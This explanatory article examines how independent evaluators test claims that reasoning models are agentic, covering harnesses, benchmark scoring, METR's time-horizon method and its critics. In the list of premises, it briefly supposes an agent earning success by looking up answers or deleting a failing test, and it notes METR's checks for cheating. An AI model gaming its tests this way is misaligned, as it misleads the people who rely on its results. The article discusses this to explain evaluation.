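# How independent evaluation tests claims that reasoning models are agentic

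## What is claimed when a reasoning model is called agentic

A reasoning model is a large language model trained to produce a long chain of intermediate thinking before it answers or acts. Developers often describe these models as agentic, meaning roughly that they can carry out tasks with many steps using tools such as a web browser or a command line, whereas an ordinary chatbot only replies to messages. Much of their evidence consists of scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring each attempt. A score is developer-reported if the company that built the model published it. In an independent evaluation, an organization that did not build the model runs a test and reports the result.

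Before anyone can test the claim, it has to be clear what the claim is, and "agentic" has no settled meaning.

### From thinking to acting

A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and computes each token from all the text before it. When asked whether 1,001 is a prime number, a model that answers at once has to begin with yes or no. A reasoning model first writes out its working, trying small divisors until it finds that 7 × 143 = 1,001, and then answers no. Researchers usually call this working the chain of thought, and they call the process of producing it "thinking".

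The two kinds of model can share the same network but differ in their training. Raschka points out in *A Technical Tour of the DeepSeek Models from V3 to V3.2* that DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 has the same architecture as the company's earlier V3 and starts from V3 as its base. Training for reasoning models relies heavily on reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts and a reward strengthens whatever led to good ones. A survey of agentic reasoning by Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) describes a widely used variant, group relative policy optimisation. The training program samples a group of answers to one question, scores them, and compares each with the rest of the group. It then adjusts the model so that the better answers become more likely.

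More thinking also tends to help during use. In its launch post for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI (2025) reported that o3's performance kept improving the longer the company let it think. Developers therefore sell many of these models with a reasoning effort setting, which controls how much the model thinks before each answer or action.

A reasoning model's thinking still ends in text, which by itself changes nothing outside the model. To act, the model needs a harness (sometimes called a scaffold), which is the software around it that supplies its prompts, tools, memory and control loop. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), gives the formula "Agentic LLM = LLM + Harness", where LLM stands for large language model. In each pass through the loop, the harness shows the model the current situation, the model thinks and names an action, and the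 harness carries out the action and adds the result to what the model reads next.

In an invented example, an online shop promises free delivery on orders of €50 or more but charges for delivery when customers spend exactly €50, and the owner asks an agent to fix this. The harness sends the model the request and a list of tools: search the code, open a file, edit a file, run the tests. The model thinks briefly and outputs a request to search for the word "delivery". The harness runs the search and adds the result, two file names, to the model's next input. The model then requests one of the files and finds a line that grants free delivery when the total is greater than 50. It concludes in its thinking that the line should include 50, and its next action changes "greater than" to "at least". Then it runs the tests, and 39 of 40 pass. The failing test covers a €50 order with a 10% voucher.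 The customer pays €45 and should also pay for delivery, but the order now ships free.

The old line had handled that order correctly by luck, because 50 is not greater than 50. Correcting it has exposed another fault in the program, which checks the total before the discount. Nothing in the owner's request pointed to this. The model reads the failed test, opens the file that applies vouchers, switches the comparison to the discounted total and runs the tests again. All 40 pass, and the model reports that it has finished.

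The model only emits text, and the harness searches, edits and runs the files. The model keeps nothing between calls, so the harness must also send back the record of earlier steps at each turn. On long tasks this record can exceed the amount of text the model can take in, and the harness must then shorten it.

Liu and colleagues write the loop as a probability. At step *t* the model has a history *h*<sub>t</sub>, which contains everything it has observed, thought and done so far. It produces a thought *z*<sub>t</sub> and then an action *a*<sub>t</sub>, and the chance of any particular pair is

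π(*z*<sub>t</sub>, *a*<sub>t</sub> | *h*<sub>t</sub>) = π<sub>reason</sub>(*z*<sub>t</sub> | *h*<sub>t</sub>) × π<sub>exec</sub>(*a*<sub>t</sub> | *h*<sub>t</sub>, *z*<sub>t</sub>).

The factor π<sub>reason</sub> is the probability of the thought given the history, and π<sub>exec</sub> is the probability of the action given the history and the thought. The full state of the shop's program does not appear on the right-hand side because the model has access only to the parts it has inspected. The equation is the ordinary probability rule for two events in sequence, so it is not a discovery about language models, but it separates two abilities that could improve at different rates. A model may diagnose the problem correctly and botch the edit, or edit cleanly based on a wrong diagnosis. A mathematics exam without tools tests almost only π<sub>reason</sub>, with a single question as the history.

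To turn the shop repair into a benchmark task, an evaluator would freeze a copy of the code as the environment (the thing the agent acts on). The evaluator would then set a budget, which is the limit on the tokens, time, attempts or money the model may use. They would also choose a grader, the program, model or person that decides whether the agent completed the task. Here the grader could be a set of tests hidden from the agent. The harness would keep a log, a step-by-step record of the model's reasoning and actions.

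A single published percentage can depend on many such choices. For example, the Chinese company Moonshot reported on its product site, Kimi, that its model Kimi K2 Thinking scored 44.9% on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions in more than 100 subjects. According to the notes to that figure, the model could search the web, browse pages and run code for at most 120 steps, with up to 48,000 tokens of thinking per step. When the record grew past the model's limit of about 256,000 tokens, the harness hid all earlier tool outputs. The grader was OpenAI's o3-mini model. Moonshot also blocked access to Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets, because benchmark material can leak from it; without the block, the score was 51.3%.

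### Defining "agentic"

In May 2026, OpenAI published *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations*, its advice to outside testers. The glossary defines an agentic system as one that uses tools to work through a task in several steps. Such a system keeps track of the task's progress, acts on an environment and does more than return "a single response to a prompt".

ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI series of benchmarks, starts from abilities. Its ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, agentic intelligence has four components:

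- exploration, which means getting information by interacting with the surroundings, since the world rarely hands it over;
- modelling, which means turning raw observations into a general picture that predicts what will happen next;
- goal-setting, which means identifying what state to aim for when rewards are sparse;
- planning and execution, which means finding a path to the goal and correcting course as new information arrives.

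OpenAI's definition describes how a system operates, which one could often check by reading the system's code. ARC Prize's describes what an agent has to be good at. Agents can have these abilities to different degrees, which only a test can measure. The definitions also differ on who determines the goal. In the shop repair, the owner supplied it, as users of commercial agents normally do, and the glossary's definition allows that. An ARC-AGI-3 player has to work out what counts as winning.

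A borderline case shows how the definitions differ. A chatbot receives a question about yesterday's football, makes one web search and answers from the results. It has used a tool and arguably taken two steps, so a lenient reader could call it agentic under OpenAI's glossary. It has explored a little but shown almost none of ARC Prize's other components. Van Duijn and colleagues define agents as systems that act, observe the effects of their actions and use that feedback to adapt how they act. The chatbot does not meet this definition, because no later action depends on what the search returned. It would start to meet it if it judged the results poor and tried a different query.

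A scripted workflow is harder to classify. Suppose a program passes each incoming invoice to a language model to extract the amount, writes the amount into a ledger and emails the supplier, always in that order. It takes several steps, uses tools, tracks its state and changes things in the world, so it fits the wording of OpenAI's glossary. Yet a programmer chose every action in advance. If the ledger rejects an entry, the script sends the email anyway or crashes. ARC Prize's definition and the textbook's both exclude it, which seems right. The glossary doesn't specify who picks the next action or whether the last result affects that choice.

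A model that writes a correct 300-line program in one go is not agentic under any of these definitions, because it acted on nothing and had no result to respond to. The task may take more intelligence than the football chatbot and the invoice script combined, and the program may be identical to what an agent would have delivered after an hour of editing and testing. Moonshot's test conditions reflect the same distinction. For LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the notes list only a cap of 128,000 thinking tokens, while for web search they list a limit of 300 steps and a cap on thinking at each step.

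The definition that best fits these cases combines elements from all three sources: a system is agentic to the extent that it can pursue a goal over many steps by choosing actions, using tools and adjusting to what happens. An agent is a system that does this. Strictly speaking, "agentic" therefore applies to a model and a harness together. An "agentic model" can only be a model trained to work well inside a harness, and developers do train for this. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to teach o3 and o4-mini how and when to use tools. In the safety document for the two models, OpenAI (2025) added that they use tools within the chain of thought, for instance to crop an image while examining it.

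### What developers have said

When OpenAI launched o3 and o4-mini on 16 April 2025, it said that "our reasoning models can agentically use and combine every tool within ChatGPT". Its example was a question about summer energy use in California, for which the model could look up utility data, write code for a forecast, draw a graph and explain the result. It could also search again if the first results fell short. This meets the definition above, though on a small scale, since OpenAI said such answers typically took under a minute. OpenAI was more reserved about the product, describing the launch in the same post as "a step toward a more agentic ChatGPT".

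Moonshot described its model Kimi K2 Thinking as "built as a thinking agent" (Willison, *Kimi K2 Thinking*, weblog, 6 November 2025). It wrote that the model could make up to 200 or 300 tool calls in a row without human interference. This number measures how long the model can keep going, so readers need the benchmark scores to judge how often it succeeds. Moonshot warned in a footnote that users of its site's chat mode might not reproduce those scores, because that mode offered fewer tools and fewer turns.

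On 1 December 2025 DeepSeek (2025) introduced two models, V3.2 and V3.2-Speciale, under the slogan "Reasoning-first models built for agents!" DeepSeek had grounds for applying the slogan to V3.2, because it had generated agent training data covering more than 1,800 environments and 85,000 complex instructions, and V3.2 was its first model to combine thinking with tool use. Speciale was the stronger reasoner, with gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad and other contests, but DeepSeek offered it without tool use. The slogan fits Speciale only if one takes Olympiad-level reasoning as a sign of how well a model would act.

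The claims of autumn 2026 are much bigger. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* calls the model "state-of-the-art on computer use, browsing, software engineering", and on three other fields. According to a footnote, the ARC-AGI-3 score came from a run with OpenAI's own harness. The choice of harness affected the score, as ARC Prize measured 62.7% with its standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's features for managing context. Anthropic followed on 9 November with the launch post *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Its product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, calls the model "our strongest lead agent", meaning one that directs other agents. Anthropic reports that in its own testing the model could coordinate hundreds of subagents, sometimes more than a thousand,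 and run loosely defined engineering work for days, whereas nineteen months earlier such work was measured in minutes.

These statements need different kinds of checking. Anyone who subscribed to ChatGPT Plus could have confirmed that o3 combined several tools. "State-of-the-art" is a comparison, and OpenAI advises testers who compare systems to hold the tasks, scoring and budget fixed and to use a shared harness or a fixed set of harnesses. "Can run for days" is a claim about capability, for which OpenAI recommends the strongest credible elicitation, meaning a set-up in which the model shows the best it can do. So a developer could be right about what its model can do even if its published lead over a rival came from a better harness.

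### The claim as an argument

Most of these announcements imply that the reasoning model can carry out multi-step tasks with tools in the kind of work people would want it to do. To draw that conclusion from benchmark results, a reader has to accept some or all of six premises.

1. Gains in reasoning carry over to acting. A model that has become better at problems it can solve by thought alone has also become better at choosing actions and responding to their results.
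2. Others can obtain the score. An evaluator with no part in building the model, running the same test under the same conditions, gets about the number that the developer published.
3. The score belongs to the model. It does not come mainly from the harness, from an unusually large budget, or from effort that the developer spent on its own model and withheld from the rivals in the table.
4. The tasks and graders measure the ability. An agent can solve the tasks as written, and the grader passes finished work and fails unfinished work. A grader for the shop repair that had no voucher order among its tests would pass the faulty first edit.
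5. The model earned its successes. It did the task, where it might have found the answer online or, in the shop's case, deleted the test that failed.
6. The successes hold in repeated use and in real work. An agent that repairs the shop once can do so nine times out of ten, and can also manage in a company's actual code, with its missing documentation and its colleagues who have to approve the change.

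Not every announcement depends on all six premises. When a developer cites Olympiad medals and speaks of agents, as DeepSeek did with Speciale, its claim depends mainly on the premise that reasoning ability carries over to acting. A developer that publishes scores from agentic benchmarks doesn't need that premise, because it has measured acting directly, but its claim depends more heavily on the other five.

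A conclusion can be true even when a premise behind it is false. If most of a score comes from the harness, the claim may still be true of the model and harness together, in which case a customer who buys both gets what was claimed. Faulty tasks can lower a score as well as raise it, because a model gets no credit for a problem that nobody could solve. But if the successes came from cheating, little of the claim may hold for those tasks.

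## How agentic ability is turned into a number

Most of the scores in these announcements are success rates, meaning the share of a benchmark's tasks that the agent completed. On an exam question, the grader compares the answer with a reference answer, so if the question is whether 1,001 is prime, it only has to find the word "no". But an agentic task rarely has one right output. Two agents could correctly repair the online shop's delivery charge with different edits in different files. The grader therefore checks the final state of the environment, for instance by running hidden tests on the edited code, and usually ignores the steps the agent took to get there.

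Some tasks produce a score on a scale, such as how much faster a program now runs, and the evaluator has to pick a cut-off for success. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) based its cut-offs on human performance. The paper comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems. On one set of tasks, an agent had to reach the target score METR had given its human testers. On a set of eight-hour research problems, it had to match the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. An agent that fell just short was counted as a failure, the same as one that made no progress.

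Near-duplicate tasks can distort the average because an agent can pass several of them with one skill. METR groups its tasks into families, and the first version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) gives the example of building crosswords of different sizes. METR therefore divides each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so sixteen crossword tasks count as much as four unrelated tasks.

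A success rate has meaning only relative to its benchmark. An agent that completes 70% of ten-minute tasks is very different from one that completes 70% of day-long tasks. Once the best models complete nearly every task, the benchmark can no longer separate them. Some benchmarks add other measures (ARC-AGI-3 takes into account how many actions an agent needs), but the two most common extensions are to run each task several times and to relate success to task length.

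### One success in several attempts, or success every time

The same agent can pass a task in the morning and fail it in the afternoon, because a model normally picks its tokens partly at random. Two measures summarise repeated attempts. The first, pass@k, is the probability of at least one success in *k* attempts. The second, pass^k, is the probability that all *k* attempts succeed. If the agent solves a task with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, then

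pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>k</sup> and pass^k = *p*<sup>k</sup>.

If an agent solves a task 80% of the time, its chance of failing four times in a row is 0.2<sup>4</sup>, or 0.16%, so its pass@4 is 99.8%. Its chance of succeeding four times in a row is 0.8<sup>4</sup>, so its pass^4 is 41%. A developer could correctly report 99.8%, 80% or 41% for the same agent on the same task.

Whether a customer should use pass@k or pass^k depends on whether anybody can recognise a good attempt. A programmer with a thorough set of tests can let the agent try four times and keep whichever version passes, so pass@4 is a fair guide. A company that lets an agent pay its invoices unattended can't screen attempts this way, and every failure costs money, so it should look at pass^k with a large *k*.

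Nobody knows *p* in advance, so evaluators have to estimate these quantities from a limited number of runs. Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, use an estimator for pass@k that they credit to Chen and colleagues (2021). If *c* of *n* runs succeeded, it gives the share of all possible selections of *k* runs that contain at least one success:

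1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. With two successes in eight runs and *k* = 4, the result is 1 − 15/70, or 79%. Putting the observed rate of 25% into the simple formula would give 68%, which is too low on average.

Unlike for the single task above, the average success rate over many tasks does not determine pass@k or pass^k. Suppose two agents both average 80% on ten tasks. One solves every task 80% of the time, so its pass@4 is 99.8% and its pass^4 is 41%. The other always solves eight of the tasks and never solves the remaining two, so its pass@4 and pass^4 are both 80%, and more attempts would change neither figure. An evaluator therefore has to calculate pass@k and pass^k for each task and then average the results. Applying the formulas to the average success rate overstates pass@k and understates pass^k, unless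 all the tasks are equally hard for the agent.

The share of tasks a model solves at least once in several attempts can be much higher than the share it solves every time. Qin and colleagues ran six models eight times each on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real faults in open-source software. These were base models, which had not yet gone through the later training that produces a chatbot or a reasoning model, so their scores don't show what current agents can do. The strongest in one harness, MiMo-V2.5-Base, had an average success rate of 37.7%. It solved 59.4% of the tasks at least once and 16.4% (82 tasks) all eight times. If it had had a 37.7% chance on every task, it would have solved about 98% at least once and probably none all eight times. A weaker model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, solved 7.4% of the tasks on an average attempt and 24.2% at least once in eight attempts, but it solved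 none every time.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon measures ability in human working time, a unit meant to keep its meaning when benchmarks change. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a human expert needs for tasks on which the model's predicted chance of success, taken from a fitted curve, is 50%. Kwa and colleagues estimate a horizon of two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, and about 110 minutes for o3. Between 2019 and early 2025, the horizon of the leading models doubled roughly every 207 days (95% confidence interval: 166 to 240 days).

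The original suite had 170 tasks from three sources:

- 66 "software atomic actions", which take a person between one and thirty seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script;
- 97 tasks from HCAST, METR's collection of software, machine learning and cybersecurity problems, which take from one minute to thirty hours;
- 7 research engineering problems from RE-Bench, each of which METR rated at eight hours.

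A typical one-minute task is to look up a simple fact on Wikipedia. One HCAST task that takes about an hour is to write a script that converts data from one format to another, inferring the conversion rules from examples. An eight-hour HCAST task is to make a program that tests trading strategies run thirty times as fast.

To find out how long such tasks take, METR paid professionals with about five years' experience on average to make timed attempts. These baseliners, as METR calls them, made more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is the square root of 1 × 4, or two hours, and the ordinary average is two and a half. The geometric mean treats "twice as long" and "half as long" as equal and opposite errors, which suits a measure based on doublings. METR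 had no usable human times for 21 tasks, so it relied on researchers' estimates.

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR publishes its estimates, describes how METR then tests the agent. Staff first use a small set of development tasks to choose and adjust a harness. They then run every task in the main suite six times independently (the original paper had about eight runs per task), with a limit on tokens and time for each run. Programs and people check the runs for signs of cheating, and several reviewers examine the suspicious ones before METR finalizes the scores. The process takes at least one to two weeks.

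The last step is to fit a curve to the passes and failures. If *t* is the length of a task and *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, the probability of success is

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log<sub>2</sub> *h* − log<sub>2</sub> *t*))).

When *t* equals *h*, the difference of the logarithms is zero and *p* is one half, as the definition requires. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the *h* and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable. To get a confidence interval, it repeatedly resamples task families, tasks and runs from the data, refits the curve to each sample and measures the spread of the results.

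For an invented model with *h* = 120 minutes and β = 0.6, the curve gives these probabilities:

| Time a human expert needs | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 30 minutes | 77% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% |
| 8 hours | 23% |

The 80% time horizon comes from the same curve. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, and each halving of the task's length multiplies the odds by exp(0.6), or about 1.8. Reaching 4 to 1 takes ln 4 / 0.6 = 2.31 halvings, which shortens the task from 120 minutes to about 24. This fivefold gap is realistic, since Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. METR's papers use natural logarithms, which give the same curve a slope of 0.87, so putting 0.6 into METR's formula for the 80% horizon would give 12 minutes instead of 24.

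The 99% horizon of this invented model would be about 36 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result.

### What a time horizon does not mean

A two-hour time horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent runs. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent could also work for a week and have a short horizon if it rarely finished anything difficult. Moonshot's claim of 200 to 300 tool calls and Anthropic's claim of engineering work lasting days are therefore not directly comparable with METR's figures. METR also doesn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them in parallel. Its typical long task is closer to debugging a complicated system,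 where each fix exposes a new fault.

A two-hour horizon means that a model is predicted to succeed about half the time across two-hour tasks, not that it has an even chance on each one. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had an estimated horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes at the time. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), two statisticians at Berkeley, found the same pattern across METR's whole dataset. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* reports that in 83% of cases, a model's runs on one task either all passed or all failed. The expected figure would have been about 60% if each run had been an independent draw with the probability from the fitted curve. Seeing an agent succeed at a particular job is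 therefore better evidence about that job than the agent's horizon is.

The human expert in the definition is also an outsider to the project. METR compares the baseliners to a new hire or a freelance contractor. When Kwa and colleagues timed people on real changes to METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. If the same ratio applied to an eight-hour task in the suite, someone who knew the code might finish it in half an hour to an hour and a half.

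The horizon measures performance mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, on tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Readers often ignore this limit. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes people reposting the chart to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. METR rejects even the narrower claim that a model with an eight-hour horizon can automate jobs, because most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score.

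### The 2026 revisions

By the start of 2026, METR was running out of tasks that were hard enough. On 29 January it published a larger suite, described in *Time Horizon 1.1*. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, for a total of 228. The number of tasks rated at eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only 5 of them, and the rest had estimated times.

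Revising the suite changed the results even for models that had not changed. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of a GPT-4 version from November 2023 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. The doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 to 131 days. METR points out that the new estimates generally lie within the old confidence intervals and that the added tasks probably had a somewhat different mix of difficulty. A 55% difference between two models' horizons could therefore result from using different versions of the test, so models should be compared only within a single version.

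METR made another correction on 3 March. Its fitting program had penalized steep slopes, which made all the curves too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

The leading model at that point was Claude Opus 4.6, with an estimate of about 12 hours. Its confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that she did not take the specific number literally, because the suite had few very long tasks and many of the human completion times for them were guesses. No task in the suite is longer than 30 hours, which is less than half the upper end of the interval. When a model passes most of the longest tasks, there are too few failures to locate the task length at which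 its success rate drops to one half, so the estimate depends on extrapolating the curve.

On 8 May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice the same day that read, "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite." The suite could still show that such models had long horizons, but it could hardly rank them. Other tests showed that agents could do tasks beyond the suite's range. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, describes MirrorCode, a benchmark built with the research group Epoch AI in which agents recreate complex programs without seeing the source code. The agents completed some tasks that would take a person weeks.

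METR published its newest results on 20 November in a post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, says the suite now includes tasks with far longer estimated human times, as well as more open-ended ones. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) cites The Information as reporting that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length keeps doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A working week is longer than any task in the previous suite, so METR can now test models on longer tasks than it could before.

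Models did less well on the open-ended tasks. In one, they had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, they scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Such tasks matter for the claim that a model is agentic because acting over many steps includes choosing a worthwhile goal and noticing when one's own result is no good. Automatic graders can rarely test either ability, but they produced most of the evidence behind the original chart.

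### Disputes over the human times

Critics have challenged both the human completion times and the fitted curve used to calculate the time horizon, and METR itself has raised some of the best objections.

The human times are imprecise. In its note on modelling assumptions, METR compared baseliners who had attempted the same task and estimated that 80% of individual times lie within a factor of about three of the task's true length. The factor is about four for researchers' estimates. Many of the tasks with the longest time ratings will be there because somebody overestimated them, as happens with the extreme values in any noisy set of measurements, so the errors do not simply cancel out. A model that passes these tasks gets credit for longer work than it did.

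METR estimated the size of this effect in two ways. Capping every task at eight hours lowered recent models' 50% horizons by 10 to 15%. The second method adds more noise to the human times, records how the horizon changes, and extrapolates back to zero noise. It lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. METR puts little trust in the exact figure and could not rule out a reduction anywhere from 0 to 60%.

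Another problem has the opposite effect and can make models' horizons look too short. METR averages only the times of people who succeeded, and only 286 of 558 human attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks did. If one person solves a task in three hours and another gives up after seven, METR rates the task at three hours, although a typical professional would need longer. The blogger ErnestScribbler reanalysed METR's data on 29 November 2026 in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the models' horizons by 28 to 47%. METR had listed this adjustment among the reasonable changes it had not been able to make for its March note.

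The baseliners' failures also affect how a 50% success rate should be interpreted. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* objects that METR's 50% and 80% targets are not tied to how reliably people complete the same tasks. Baseliners failed almost half the time on the longer suites, which casts doubt on the common assumption that a competent professional nearly always finishes an eight-hour task, though some baseliners presumably gave up on tasks they could have finished with more time or a stronger incentive. An agent that succeeds on half of the eight-hour tasks may therefore perform closer to the people METR hired than "50%" suggests, though that would not make it reliable enough for unattended work.

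### Disputes over the curve

The logistic curve predicts that a strong model is almost certain to succeed on very short tasks, but strong models occasionally fail them. The fitting procedure penalizes a failure on a task with a predicted success rate of 99.9% ten times as heavily as a failure on a task with a predicted rate of 50% (the penalties are the logarithms of 1,000 and 2). Reducing these penalties flattens the curve, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length.

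METR demonstrated the effect by taking Opus 4.6's results and changing every failure on tasks under 15 minutes into a success. The altered results were strictly better, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours. This is a serious defect for users, because a model's 50% horizon should not fall by a quarter when it stops making silly mistakes on trivial tasks.

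METR responded by trying other curves. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%. A version that gives all models the same slope best predicted results on task families left out of the fit. METR concluded that most of the alternatives stay inside the published confidence intervals, which is true but a weak test because the intervals are so wide.

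Nguyen and Fithian challenge a more basic assumption of the standard curve, that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for a model by the same amount. They dropped this assumption and estimated the relation from data on 228 tasks and 26 models. Difficulty rose steadily with human time over most of the range but was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's chart. Their curves also predicted held-out results better than the standard one on all twelve of their measures.

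The flat stretch mostly affects models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, a range today's leading models passed some time ago. The warning about long tasks is more relevant to current claims. Difficulty may not keep rising steadily beyond 30 hours, and a new flat stretch there would make the horizon jump with little gain in ability. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, because the fit does not use release dates. METR has conceded that human time is "a very imperfect proxy" for how hard models find a task.

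The choice of tasks probably matters more than the choice of curve, and METR agrees. About 15% of the suite is public, including all five of the remaining RE-Bench problems. Leaving out the public tasks cut the estimate for Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR attributes the drop to the model being unusually good at optimisation problems, which make up most of RE-Bench. The model could also have seen the tasks in training, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR found no sign of memorisation in some simple checks. Even if METR is right, a handful of tasks added almost five hours to the estimate.

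The trend has held up better than the individual figures. An error that affects all models equally does not change the doubling time. For example, if all the human times were twice as long as they should be, every horizon would double but the doubling time would stay the same. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that grows with task length, however, would change the doubling time. If METR's strongest baseliners tended to take on the hardest tasks, those tasks would be rated too short, and the newest models would be further ahead than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test this with the public data and has asked METR for the figures needed to do so.

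## Whether reasoning ability carries over to agentic tasks

METR's tasks test agentic ability directly, but some model announcements lead with results in mathematics or science and leave readers to infer that a model that reasons better will also do better on agentic tasks.

There are good reasons to expect reasoning ability to carry over to agentic tasks. In the shop repair, for example, tracing the failed test to a second fault took reasoning. Catching mistakes matters most on long tasks, because small error rates compound. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and any uncorrected mistake ruins the task. It will complete a 100-step task about 37% of the time. If it repairs nine in ten of its mistakes, its effective error rate drops to 0.1% per step, and it completes the task about 90% of the time.

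Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, examined agents' logs from three benchmarks. Agents that repaired a faulty tool call or a missed instruction during a run were 1.5 to 4 times as likely to succeed. Agents that checked their results, for example by writing tests, were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed. This doesn't prove that checking caused the success, since easier tasks may also leave an agent more room to check its work.

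Agentic tasks require skills that exams do not test. An agent has to keep track of a growing record, call its tools correctly, and stop thinking when running a test would answer the question sooner. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026) reviewed 27 papers on how agents fail. Models are fairly good at picking the right tool for a single request, but much worse at remembering the state of a task over several turns or deciding whether to use a tool at all. Some web agents that completed 40 to 50% of short tasks completed fewer than 10% when the same tasks came after a long history, even though the information they needed was still in their input.

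In travel planning, stronger reasoning helped, but most of the improvement came from software outside the model. According to Albayaydh and colleagues, GPT-4 produced an itinerary that met every constraint only 0.6% of the time. Stronger reasoning models raised this to about 10%, and adding external programs that checked the plans raised it to about 65% in the best case.

### OpenAI's o1 in a workflow and in an open loop

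An early dispute concerned o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 48.9% of SWE-bench Verified, but the researcher Alejandro Cuadron got 30% on the same benchmark, according to The Decoder's *New o1 benchmark raises more questions about AI benchmarking in general*. OpenAI had used Agentless, a harness that takes the model through fixed steps, while Cuadron used OpenHands, which lets the model choose each action. With OpenHands, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model, solved 53%, and DeepSeek's much cheaper V3 did about as well as o1.

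A test that prescribes the procedure measures little of what makes a system agentic. OpenAI's figure was good evidence that o1 could diagnose faults and write repairs when a program determined each next step, but Cuadron's figure seemed to show that o1 could not choose those steps itself.

A follow-up study undermined that interpretation. In *The Danger of Overthinking* (2025), Cuadron, Li and colleagues again ran o1 in OpenHands, with reasoning effort set to high. o1 solved 29.1% of the tasks when it had to write its actions as text for the harness to interpret. With native function calling, where the model requests tools in a structured format that its interface supports, it solved 47.7%, almost the same as OpenAI's figure. The model, the benchmark and the basic harness were the same, so most of the original gap probably came from how o1 had to issue its actions.

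Cuadron and colleagues doubted that native function calling explained the whole improvement. It raised o1's score only from 36% to 41% on a separate test of tool use over several turns, and they did not identify what else might have helped. Still, the 30% result no longer supports the claim that o1 was a poor agent. It shows that an unsuitable interface can make a model that reasons well fail more than a third of the tasks it would otherwise solve.

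### Overthinking

The study's main subject was overthinking, which Cuadron and colleagues define as relying too heavily on internal reasoning and failing to seek or use feedback from the environment. They describe three forms:

- analysis paralysis, where the agent keeps planning and makes little progress;
- rogue actions, where it issues a chain of dependent actions without waiting to see whether the first one worked;
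- premature disengagement, where it stops because it has predicted the outcome without checking it.

"The Danger of Overthinking" tested 19 models on SWE-bench Verified. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then rated roughly 4,000 logs for overthinking on a scale from 0 to 10, without being told which runs had succeeded. Four experts rated 20 of the logs, and their scores agreed closely with Claude's. Models with higher overthinking scores solved fewer tasks. Reasoning models had an average overthinking score of 3.5, compared with 2.2 for the others.

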